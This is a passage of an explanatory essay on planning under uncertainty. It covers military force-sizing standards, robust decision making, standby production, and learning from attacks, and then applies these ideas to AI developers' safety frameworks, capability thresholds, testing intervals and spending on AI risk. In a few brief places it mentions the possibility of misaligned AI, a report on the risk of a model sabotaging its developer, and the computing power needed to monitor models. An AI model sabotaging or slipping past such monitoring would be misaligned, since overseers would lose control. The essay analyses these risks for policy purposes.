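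More aircraft would not help during those five days, but missiles fired from beyond the range of the air defences might, and so might early attacks on bridges and narrow roads to slow the army. Davis also thought a permanent headquarters, ready to command all the services together, would save time at the start. A planner who compared only numbers of squadrons would miss these options. Computers can now simulate thousands of such combinations, but officials still have to decide which missions matter and whether 100 km is the right goal.

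### Where to stop spending

A planner who prepares for every danger can justify buying almost anything. Davis, Gompert and Kugler conceded that a call for unlimited adaptability would be a blank cheque. Davis therefore made working within a budget part of his definition of capabilities-based planning. Officials first estimate how well they could deal with each danger, and at what risk, then set the budget and choose within it.

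One way to compare purchases is to score each one on how much it would help in different kinds of war and with other aims, such as reassuring allies, and then consider its cost. In an example with invented numbers, a $50 million package of small bombs and a $600 million extra squadron of F-22 fighters each raise the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2 out of 10.

Such a ranking helps officials decide what to buy first, but not when to stop buying. Davis says there is no rigorous way to decide that, and defence budgets end up smaller than planners would like and larger than those competing for the same money would like. Sometimes planners stop because they see little use for more. The United States keeps enough parachute forces to drop a brigade but not a division, because a larger drop would be expensive and the Pentagon could identify few situations that called for one.

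The two-war standard lets planners stop when they have enough forces for two wars, but that limit is only as firm as the assumptions they choose. A planner who assumes less warning or weaker allies can raise the requirement without changing the standard.

Break-even analysis can make the choice clearer. On Ochmanek and colleagues' figures, a force for two major wars costs $45 billion a year more than a force for one. Suppose the larger force's only benefit were to lower the chance of a second war by one percentage point a year. It would be worth the extra money if such a war would do more than $4.5 trillion of damage. Officials may disagree about the damage and the reduction in risk, but those are easier to argue about than whether two is the right number of wars.

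### Enough units, but not good enough

In 2017 the Pentagon still used a version of the two-war standard, although Russia and China had become much more dangerous than the regional powers the standard was designed for. Ochmanek and colleagues found that American forces were larger than one major war required, but were falling behind the modernising forces of Russia and China. They thought the United States could plausibly lose its next war, even though it spent 2.7 times as much on its military as China and six times as much as Russia.

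Ochmanek and colleagues expected that in a war over Taiwan in 2020, American forces with their existing weapons and methods would have great difficulty winning control of the air, however many fighter squadrons and carriers took part. In Europe, they expected extra army brigades to make almost no difference to the defence of the Baltic states unless the United States also changed where it kept its forces. They recommended longer-range missiles, stocks of weapons near the likely battlefields, and three heavy brigades in or near the Baltic states.

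They blamed part of this weakness on the two-war standard, because it discouraged the Pentagon from cutting units and so left less money to modernise them. Their modernised force for one major war carries the opposite risk. It should be able to defeat any single opponent, but while it was fighting, it might have too little left to deter another.

Despite their criticism, Ochmanek and colleagues preferred the two larger forces in their table, because either would cost only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of national income more than the smallest. They objected mainly to the order of spending, and wanted the Pentagon to make sure it could beat the strongest single opponent before it paid for forces to fight a second war.

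Recent events had made them wary of relying on forecasts. In 2012 the Pentagon planned to keep reducing its forces in Europe and to stop sizing the military for long occupations like those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Within three years Russia had seized Crimea, the jihadist group Islamic State had overrun large parts of Syria and driven back American-trained forces in Iraq, and the United States had suspended its plan to withdraw combat troops from Afghanistan.

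### The current American standard

The Trump administration, which calls the Defense Department the Department of War, released its *2026 National Defense Strategy* in January 2026. One section covers what the strategy calls the "simultaneity problem", the danger that opponents might act together (McBrien, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, 2026). The department's answer is to ask more of its allies. It says it is neither America's duty nor in the nation's interest "to act everywhere on our own" (*Department of War Releases National Defense Strategy*, 2026).

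Analysts disagree about whether this ends the two-war standard. In *Simultaneity*, Montgomery reads the strategy as an admission that the United States cannot realistically plan to fight two major wars at once and should concentrate on deterring China, accepting greater risk in Europe and the Middle East. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, instead describes a two-conflict standard in which allies take over the second conflict. The two readings are compatible, because American forces alone may need to fight only one major war while the United States and its allies together still need to be able to fight two.

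Assigning the second war to allies does not reduce the forces it requires. Ochmanek and colleagues estimate that a war with Russia would take 28 American fighter squadrons and nine army brigades. If the United States leaves that war to the Europeans, they have to supply equivalent forces on top of what planners already expected of them. They would need years to buy the equipment and train the people, even though the United States can change its standard in a day.

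Montgomery notes that American forces were already in combat when he wrote, which tested the decision to accept more risk outside Asia. Before the new strategy appeared, Hoffman (2025) had argued in *The Next National Defense Strategy* against restoring the old standard, partly because the national debt had reached $36 trillion and annual interest payments might exceed $1 trillion. He proposed sizing forces by missions ranked in order of priority.

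The Stimson Center, another Washington research institute, credits the administration with admitting that resources are limited, but criticizes it for still promising to deal with lesser threats. It also argues that the United States keeps forces that make its allies' contribution optional. Cutting those forces would give the allies a stronger reason to spend, but if the cuts came before the allies had built replacements, nobody would be ready for the second war.

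## Testing plans against many threats and keeping them adjustable

A force-sizing standard gives planners a fixed target, but the threat may change before they reach it. They can look for a plan that does tolerably well against many threats, or buy less at first and arrange to expand the force quickly if necessary. Analysts at RAND combined the two approaches in *robust decision making*, which extends the kind of testing that Davis recommended for choosing forces.

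Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, calls a plan robust if it does well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of plausible futures. Planners usually try to agree on what the future will look like and then choose the best plan for it. In robust decision making, they start with a plan and look for conditions in which it would fail, so people who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do.

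The procedure has four steps, which planners repeat as often as they need to:

1. Officials and analysts list their goals, the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, and the rival theories about how actions lead to results.
2. They propose several plans, and a computer simulates each one under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails.
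4. They compare the plans, usually by regret, then revise the weak ones and test them again.

For the second step, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues expect analysts to use hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions (*Air Force Capability Development Planning*, 2019). Popper explains that analysts often spread these evenly across the plausible range of each uncertainty instead of drawing them at random, and assign no probabilities at this stage. In the third step, called *scenario discovery*, an algorithm searches for a short description that fits most of the failures, such as "little warning and no nearby bases".

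### Finding where a plan fails

A larger version of the 40-or-100 example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the threat may require 40, 100 or 160 units, and each missing unit may cause damage worth 2, 4 or 6. The planner can also pay 5 to keep a factory on standby, which may be able to supply 0, 30 or 60 extra units in time, at 1.5 each. Three uncertainties with three values each make 27 futures. The planner counts a plan as failing in any future where its regret is above 100.

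| Plan | Failures in 27 futures | Regret if only 40 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 40, with standby factory | 12 | 5 |
| Buy 100, no factory | 6 | 60 |
| Buy 100, with standby factory | 4 | 65 |
| Buy 130, with standby factory | 1 | 95 |

The plan to buy 100 units without a factory fails whenever the threat requires 160 units and each missing unit causes damage of at least 4. Adding the factory prevents the two failures in which it can supply 60 units in time. Buying another 30 units in advance prevents three more. The one remaining failure occurs only if the threat requires 160 units, the factory supplies nothing in time, and damage is at its highest. The planner can now investigate whether the factory would deliver in time.

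One failure in 27 cases does not mean a 4 per cent chance of failure, because that figure assumes the cases are equally likely, and Luce and Raiffa found a problem with that assumption.

The last step uses probabilities to find the break-even point between plans. The 130-unit plan costs 35 more than buying 100 units and no factory if the threat requires 40 or 100 units. If the threat requires 160 units, the larger plan costs 160 less, assuming that each missing unit costs 4 and the factory can supply 30. The larger plan therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of a 160-unit threat is above about 18 per cent.

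Popper illustrates the same step with a chart showing how the regret of four plans changes with the odds of a stressful scenario. One plan does best when the scenario is unlikely and another when it is likely. A third is second best at most odds, which makes it a sensible choice for officials who cannot agree on the odds. An analyst who wanted the best plan, or who looked at only two or three scenarios, would probably have discarded the third plan. Popper adds that a plan can have no regret and still turn out badly, because all the alternatives may be worse.

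The method depends on having a model to run. Air Force staff at a workshop described by Leftwich and colleagues worried that suitable models might not exist and that they had too few people to do the work. Leftwich and colleagues suggested starting with a mostly qualitative trial lasting 8 to 12 months. Popper proposes asking experts to write down their beliefs about cause and effect, and using those as the model. Critics may call such models arbitrary, but he replies that officials already argue from similar models without stating them. Writing the beliefs down makes disagreements easier to find but doesn't make the beliefs more accurate. Even thousands of runs can't reveal an attack that the model leaves out, such as drones launched from a lorry beside the airfield.

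### RAND's munitions study

In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues used the method to look for a mix of bombs and missiles for American aircraft that would do well across a wide range of threats and budgets. Brooks, Bankes and Bennett had studied the Air Force's weapon mix in the 1990s with an earlier form of this kind of analysis, in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*.

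The 2016 study combined two computer models. One matched weapons to targets within a campaign, and the other generated possible histories, each a series of military campaigns over 20 years. Lempert and colleagues tested alternative weapon mixes against many thousands of these histories, so the first model had to be fast. Testing ten mixes against 10,000 histories of five campaigns each would mean simulating 500,000 campaigns, which would take nearly a year at one minute per campaign.

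Lempert and colleagues began with a broad range of mixes, then examined candidates that seemed more robust. They searched for scenarios that exposed the plans' weaknesses and studied how one plan, Big+Deter-Mixed, performed in a moderate scenario and an extreme one. They identified one strategy that held up across a wide range of futures.

The robust strategy depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing used ones after each campaign. For example, suppose two governments each aim to hold 100 missiles, fire 70 in a campaign, and can produce 20 a year. One orders replacements at once, and the other waits until its stock falls below 25. If a second campaign two years later requires 80 missiles, the first government has 70 and the second has 30, a difference that a planner comparing only their targets would miss.

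The study was a proof of concept based on simulated campaigns, but American experience in 2026 supports its emphasis on restocking. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* reports that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have used up about half the stock of some American weapons, including Tomahawk cruise missiles and air-launched JASSM missiles. Both take three to four years to produce, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* CSIS's *Last Rounds?* adds that deliveries of key munitions will be fairly low in the near term because past orders were small, and that missiles bought with new money will take years to arrive.

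### The value of being able to buy later

A plan can be robust without being adjustable. A defender who buys 100 units when the threat could require either 40 or 100 is safe in both cases and never has to change the plan. *Robustness and Adaptiveness Analysis of Future Fleets* (2009), which studies military transport aircraft, therefore examines both when an option is robust and when planners can adapt it to new challenges. Adaptability is valuable if it costs less than preparing fully in advance.

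In the 40-or-100 example, suppose the large threat has a probability of 0.3 and a missing unit again costs 4. Without a standby factory, a planner who minimises expected cost buys 100 units, because 0.3 is above the break-even probability of 0.25. With a factory, the planner can buy 40 units and pay 5 for standby. If the large threat appears, the factory produces a share *f* of the 60 missing units in time.

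The planner pays 45 whatever happens. Against the large threat, the late units add 1.5 × 60*f*, or 90*f*, and the units that do not arrive add 4 × 60(1 − *f*), or 240 − 240*f*. The expected cost is therefore

45 + 0.3(240 − 150*f*) = 117 − 45*f*

Waiting is cheaper than buying 100 if *f* exceeds 17/45, or about 0.38, which means the factory has to supply at least 23 of the 60 missing units in time. If it can supply 45, *f* is 0.75 and the expected cost falls to 83.25.

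The planner can do better still by combining the two approaches. Suppose the factory can supply 30 units in time, however large the shortfall. The expected cost is then 94.5 if the planner buys 40 units in advance and 88.5 if the planner buys 70. The planner should buy in advance the units the factory could not supply in time, and leave the rest until the threat appears.

Standby capacity can also let advisers agree on a plan when they disagree about the odds. If *f* is 0.75, 40 units with a standby factory is the cheapest of the three options for any probability of the large threat between about 0.04 and 0.43, so advisers who put that probability at 0.1 and 0.4 both prefer this plan. A worst-case planner would still buy 100 units, because the standby plan would cost 135 against the large threat even if every late unit arrived in time.

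### Reserves, people and equipment

A reserve of finished weapons is available sooner than weapons not yet built, but the planner must pay for it in advance. It is most useful when the defender knows roughly how much protection it needs but not where. Suppose an attacker will strike one of four sites, and stopping the attack takes 40 interceptors. Putting 40 at every site takes 160. Putting ten at each and holding 30 in a mobile reserve takes 70, provided the reserve arrives before the first ten run out. In *Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty*, Gompert, Davis and colleagues (2008) apply similar reasoning to whole armed forces, saying that a good global strategy must include the ability to move forces and money between regional commands as circumstances change.

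Spare production capacity costs less to keep than a full reserve, but it is useful only if the warning is longer than the production time. If a production line takes three years to deliver its first missile and the warning is one year, no missiles arrive in time and *f* is zero. The government could shorten the wait by stockpiling the parts that take longest to make.

Factories cannot supply trained people, as Britain's shortage of pilots in 1940 showed. A government can keep a *cadre*, a small group of experienced people who can train recruits when the force has to grow. If one instructor can train five operators a year, a country that may need 1,000 more within a year must already have 200 instructors. Employing those instructors in peacetime is far cheaper than employing 1,000 operators, but they have to keep their own skills up to date.

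General-purpose equipment helps when the defender doesn't know which type of attack will come. Suppose there are two possible threats, and each requires 40 units of a different specialised defence, priced at 1 per unit. Preparing for both costs 80. If a general-purpose unit that works against either threat costs 1.4, then 40 of them cost 56. The general-purpose option is cheaper as long as its unit price is below 2. But if both threats appear at once, the defender is 40 units short, so the planner still has to decide how many simultaneous threats to prepare for.

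### Deciding in advance what will trigger a change

According to Popper, a plan that is adaptive from the start consists of "if–then" statements. Its designers decide beforehand which signals to watch for and how they will respond. Popper distinguishes this from looking for another plan when the first one goes wrong, which any competent official will do.

Popper recommends choosing the signals through *assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed in the early 1990s. Planners look for the assumptions a plan depends on, including unstated ones. For each, they identify signals that it is about to fail, actions that would make it more likely to hold, and hedges in case it does not.

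Britain assumed that German fighters could not reach England. Helping to defend France was a way to keep that assumption true, and preparing a fighter group in the south-west was a hedge in case it failed. A signal that an assumption is failing is useful only if it comes early enough for the response to work. The German attack in May 1940 was an unmistakable signal, but it came too late for Britain to train many pilots.

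Suppose the standby factory needs three months to start up and then makes five units a month. With 12 months' warning, it can supply 45 units. Each month that officials spend deciding reduces the supply by five units and raises the expected cost by 3.75. A five-month delay raises the expected cost to 102, so the planner would have done better to buy 100 units at the start. Checking for the signal infrequently also causes delay, which is one reason AI developers have to decide how often to test their models.

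### Learning from attacks

Some defenders can wait for an attack and learn from it. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that, under certain conditions, a defender who starts with no knowledge of the weaknesses can do nearly as well as the best fixed plan, even one designed by someone who knew them all. Experts in computer security usually advise against waiting, and recommend finding weaknesses before attackers do.

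Their model represents a computer system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as breaking into a public web server and moving from there to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. In each round, the defender sets the allocation, and then the attacker, who may know it, chooses a route and collects a reward. The defender then sees which steps the attacker used, but does not need to know the value of the rewards or anything about steps no attacker has used.

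The defender gives each known attack step a weight, multiplies that weight whenever an attacker uses the step, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose three steps are equally easy to defend, and attackers have used one of them five times and the others once each. With a multiplier of 1.25, the first step gets 55 per cent of the budget and the others get 22.5 per cent each. With a multiplier of ten, the defender would overreact by giving the first step almost everything. Barth and colleagues reduce the multiplier towards 1 as attacks accumulate, so that the defender reacts less to each new one.

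They measure success by the attacker's average profit, which is the reward minus the cost of the attack. Compared with the best fixed plan, learning from attacks increases this profit by at most

*B*√(ln *m* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *m* + *c*)/*T*

Here *B* is the defender's budget, *m* is the number of possible steps, *T* is the number of attacks, and *c* is the average amount by which one unit of budget raises the cost of a step. The table gives this limit as a share of the budget when *c* is 1 for every step.

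| Attacks so far | 10 possible steps | 10,000 possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 170% |
| 100 | 14% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% |

After 1,000 attacks, multiplying the number of possible weaknesses by a thousand only about doubles the limit. The defender doesn't have to find every weakness, because those that attackers never use do no harm.

Learning from attacks can work better than planning ahead if the planner misjudges what the attacker wants. Suppose a system has ten similar targets and only one is valuable to the attacker. A planner who does not know which one has to divide the budget equally, which makes the attacker's return on its spending ten times what it would be against a planner who knew. A defender who watches the attacks soon finds out where to spend the money. Watching attacks also helps when attackers know only some of the weaknesses.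 If a software company finds five equally serious flaws but attackers are exploiting only one, it can concentrate on that one.

The comparison is with a plan that never changes or, in an extension, one that changes a fixed number of times. A defender who both studied the system and learned from attacks might do better than either.

The result also depends on three conditions. First, the defender must be able to observe attacks, so the result does not cover a thief who copies data without leaving a trace. Second, the defender must be able to move the budget without penalty. A company can reassign its security staff within days, but a government cannot convert a radar station into a minesweeper. Third, no single attack can be catastrophic.

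The last condition matters because the defender starts by protecting nothing. The first attack meets no resistance, and neither does the first use of any newly discovered step. One undefended loss has little effect on an average over 1,000 attacks, but that average is irrelevant if the first attack destroys what the defender is protecting. With ten steps and one attack, the attacker's extra profit under the formula can be as high as 4.4 times the budget. Even the best fixed plan cannot cut the attacker's profit by more than the budget, so the formula guarantees nothing useful until the sixth attack.

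Barth and colleagues accept that their approach is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no chance afterwards to use what it has learned. A hospital might therefore protect its only copy of patients' records in advance, and adjust its defences against fraudulent emails as it learns from attacks.

### Ignored warnings, hidden signals and budget cuts

An adjustable plan works only if officials act on warnings. In the standby example, suppose the factory could make up 75 per cent of the shortfall if officials acted promptly, but there is an even chance that they will ignore the warning. The average value of *f* is then 0.375, just below the break-even point, so the planner should buy 100 units at the start. Such odds are plausible, since the Air Ministry took three months to answer Dowding's warning about Britain's open flanks.

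Popper gives several reasons why organisations respond slowly. Junior analysts know how uncertain their evidence is, but the summaries they send to their superiors leave out much of that uncertainty. Planning teams under pressure do not welcome late doubts, especially after early successes. The Pentagon's official scenarios take so much negotiation between the armed services that nobody wants to reopen them once approved. Planners can then end up treating a scenario as a fixed assumption, even though it was meant to help them think about uncertainty.

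Agreeing on the trigger and the response in advance should help, because officials then have to justify doing nothing when the trigger is met. But Popper knew of no complete example of such a system in American national security, so there is little evidence of how well it would work under political pressure.

Adversaries can also interfere with the signals, as Ukraine did by hiding its drones and the Soviet Union did at its 1955 air display. They can watch the defender's reserves too. RAND analyst Alan Vick warned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that an enemy could learn how many long-range missiles the United States has and plan for when they run out.

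Planners can reduce the danger by watching for things that are expensive to hide or fake, such as missile sites under construction. They can also act on weaker evidence and accept some false alarms. In the standby example with *f* at 0.75, a false alarm means paying 67.5 for 45 units that nobody needs. Waiting still has a lower expected cost than buying 100 units, as long as a small threat sets off the alarm less than about 35 per cent of the time. However, officials who have paid for one false alarm may be slower to act on the next.

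Reserves are also tempting to cut. In the example, the large threat does not appear seven times in ten, and the standby factory then looks like a waste of money. Closing it before the threat is known saves 5, but if *f* would have been 0.75, it also raises the expected cost of a shortage by 33.75. The official who makes the cut gets credit for the saving, but a successor may have to deal with the shortage. The Admiralty made this kind of saving when it shelved its magnetic minesweeping equipment.

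The people who watch for warning signs are vulnerable for the same reason. Popper observes that governments often create foresight offices with fanfare and then let them decline, because busy colleagues see them as a distraction. The offices that survive have made their work useful to the rest of the organisation. Reserves may also last longer if they have an everyday use, for example if a standby factory makes spare parts or weapons for export.

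CSIS recommends multiyear contracts for munitions. These give manufacturers a reason to keep production lines open and make it harder for a government to cancel orders in a quiet year. But they make the plan harder to adjust, because a government that has committed to one type of missile for several years has less money to spend on another if the threat changes.

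## Setting AI safety effort before a model's abilities are known

A company training a new AI model must decide how much safety work to do, and which safeguards to build, before anyone can test the finished model. The model might be able to break into well-defended computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. It may also act in ways its developers never intended. The main unknown is therefore what the model itself can do, more than the strength of an outside attacker.

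Most leading developers have published safety frameworks for this problem, which usually work as follows:

1. The developer chooses a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards.
2. It tests its models for signs of that ability.
3. It keeps a *safety buffer*, a margin between the measured ability and the threshold, to cover measurement error and any growth before the next test.
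4. If a model uses up the buffer, the developer investigates, applies the stronger safeguards or holds the model back.

This is an if–then plan of the kind Popper recommends, with a test result as the signal. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists eight companies whose frameworks include conditions for halting development. The same company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, so how it handles unclear results matters a great deal.

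### Three frameworks and what they do in doubt

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misaligned AI |
| At the threshold | Planned safeguards, with the remaining risk explained in public reports | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": no further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | A response plan, usually with stronger safeguards |
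| If tests are inconclusive | Argues the case in a report | In August 2026, tightened security and paused some work | Investigates, then acts or moves the alert level |

The companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. All three worry that AI will speed up AI research so much that nobody can keep up with the risks. One way to meet the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for automation to double the pace of progress. If the effective scale of AI training would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one version of its Critical threshold at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A company whose pace had tripled might therefore have met Anthropic's threshold but not this version of OpenAI's Critical threshold, although OpenAI also has a lower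 High threshold for the same danger.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit buffer, an "alert threshold" meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level. They may then apply safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also recognises that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, so it tests conservatively. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into that than it does.

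In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

In August, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was tightening security and pausing any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It released the model two days later.

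OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is the purpose of a buffer. Its framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only some of the work. Less than four weeks after the first warning, it judged for itself that the new safeguards were good enough.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, without having established that the model needed them. The threshold for needing them depended on how much a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this danger for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, which had more knowledge of the subject.

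Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, a model could keep the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Even without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, Anthropic therefore had to apply stronger safeguards unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold.

As in the 40-or-100 example, a small chance of danger justifies precaution when a mistake would be very harmful. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an expected loss of 50 times their cost, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent. A test that finds a model "probably" below the capability threshold is therefore not enough to rule them out, because the remaining chance of danger could still be above 2 per cent.

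Precaution also caused fairly little disruption in this case. Anthropic had published plans for the safeguards seven months earlier, when its teams were already building them. The safeguards focused on a narrow set of weapons-related topics, so most users would seldom notice them. If a developer reaches a threshold with no safeguards ready, it has to choose between delaying the model and accepting the risk, and a false alarm is then far more disruptive.

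### How faster progress uses up the buffer

In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With tests six months apart, task length grew 1.8-fold between tests at the old rate and grows 3.2-fold at the new one. To keep that growth at 1.8-fold, a developer now has to test about every three months.

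Anthropic instead lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The table shows when less frequent but more thorough testing is better. It gives the ratio of a model's true ability to its last measured ability just before the next test, assuming that a rushed test detects only two-thirds of true ability.

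| Testing plan | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough, every six months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Rushed, every three months | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Thorough, every three months | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Thorough tests twice a year leave a smaller gap than rushed tests four times a year at the old rate, but a larger gap at the new rate. Anthropic's decision could therefore have been right at the time and wrong two years later, even if the quality of its tests did not change.

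When safeguards take time to prepare, the faster rate shortens the safe interval between tests by a larger proportion. With a fourfold buffer, a model takes 14 months to reach the threshold at the old rate and 7.2 months at the new one. If the safeguards take three months to prepare at either rate, the longest safe interval between tests falls from 11 months to 4.2.

A developer can avoid some of this by testing after a set amount of progress instead of a set number of months. The 2024 policy also required a new assessment whenever a model's effective computing power had quadrupled. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Google DeepMind may test more often if progress is using up its buffer too fast.

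Nobody has a reliable way to decide how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective computing power, but the company found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish such a margin. It dropped the number in 2024 because the science was too immature to support it. That was an honest response to the uncertainty, but it left outsiders with no figure to check.

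Task length is only a rough measure of danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can work on a program for a day may be little help in making weapons. Yet one short answer might supply the step an attacker is missing. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough for an attack that the attacker can easily repeat, but useless for one that has to work first time. A developer can use the 3.2-fold growth to judge how quickly its test results go out of date, but the growth does not mean that the risk has tripled.

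Records of past progress also lag, because the research behind a new model happens before anyone can test it. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting a doubling of progress that the company either observes or expects. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold, citing future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document from the day before, the company's newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing described a trend rather than that particular model.

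The evidence suggested an acceleration close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time, but Anthropic has not published the forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted early or late.

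### How much to spend

A threshold can help a developer decide when to act, but it doesn't determine how much society should spend on preparing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the spending decision as a choice between consuming income now and using some of it to improve the chance of survival. Spending should rise until another dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected loss.

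How much to spend on AI safety depends on the value of a life, the size and timing of the risk, how much spending can reduce it, and whether future generations count. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

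Jones then builds a fuller model, in which most combinations of assumptions justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations are given no weight. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, reports that the best amount in the model is about four times the American defence budget if spending can remove half the risk. That amount falls to 5.9 per cent of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, or to 8.3 per cent if the risk itself is half as large. It rises to 29.5 per cent if future generations are valued.

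A simpler calculation shows why the effectiveness of spending matters so much. It values removing a 1 per cent risk at 5 per cent of GDP a year, and assumes that each 1 per cent of GDP spent removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed by each 1% of GDP | Best annual spending, in whole percentage points | Smallest risk that justifies the first 1% |
|---|---|---|
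| 90% | 1% of GDP | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% of GDP | 0.4% |
| 10% | Nothing | 2% |

Optimal spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective, because a little is enough if it works very well, and the money is better spent elsewhere if it hardly works. Hausken found a similar pattern for defenders facing increasingly rich attackers. Spending can still be worthwhile when effectiveness is uncertain. If the 50 and 10 per cent cases are equally likely, the first 1 per cent of GDP prevents an expected loss of 1.5 per cent of GDP, and may also reveal which case is true.

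The model's weakest input is its estimate of the risk. Governments could see Covid deaths by the time they acted, but nobody has data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give an exact figure for the right amount to spend. The model is more useful for break-even analysis, since officials who strongly disagree about the risk may still agree that it exceeds the break-even point of 0.4 per cent. The model weighs costs and benefits for society as a whole, but a company that would bear only a small part of the damage has reason to spend less.

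In July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The research team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share.

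The pledge covered a share of the company's 2023 computing power, so even if kept, it would soon have looked small. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20 per cent of what it has today is less than 1 per cent of what it will have in three years.

The more recent *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also gives a figure of about 20 per cent, but this is an estimate of the computing power needed to monitor the company's models, as a share of that used to run them. If a company used half its computing power to run monitored models, monitoring would take the equivalent of a tenth of the total. The estimate covers one safeguard in daily use and leaves out safety research, staff and the cost of delays. Anthropic's policy makes an officer responsible for ensuring that safety work has sufficient resources, but does not set a share of the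 company's resources for it. Outsiders cannot tell from these sources how much either company spends on safety overall.

### Preparing for early or late arrival

Planners also have to decide whether to fund work for an early or a late arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in two years and otherwise arrives in ten, and that the world will have done 10 units of safety work by the early date and 100 by the late one. If each doubling of the total does the same amount of good, the expected value of one more unit is proportional to 0.3/10, or 0.03, in the early case and 0.7/100, or 0.007, in the late one. The extra unit should go to the early case even though it is less likely, and this holds as long as its probability is above about 9 per cent.

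The case for concentrating on danger that arrives early is that few other people will have had time to help by then. If the danger comes later, today's planners will get another chance, with more money and a better idea of what the models are like. Much of the early work, such as better tests, will also still be useful then.

However, some of the most valuable work takes longer than two years. Suppose a unit spent on training researchers produces five units of work by the late date and none by the early one. It is then worth 5 × 0.007, or 0.035, which is slightly more than a unit of emergency work. A planner who treats every year as the last before the danger arrives will never make such investments.

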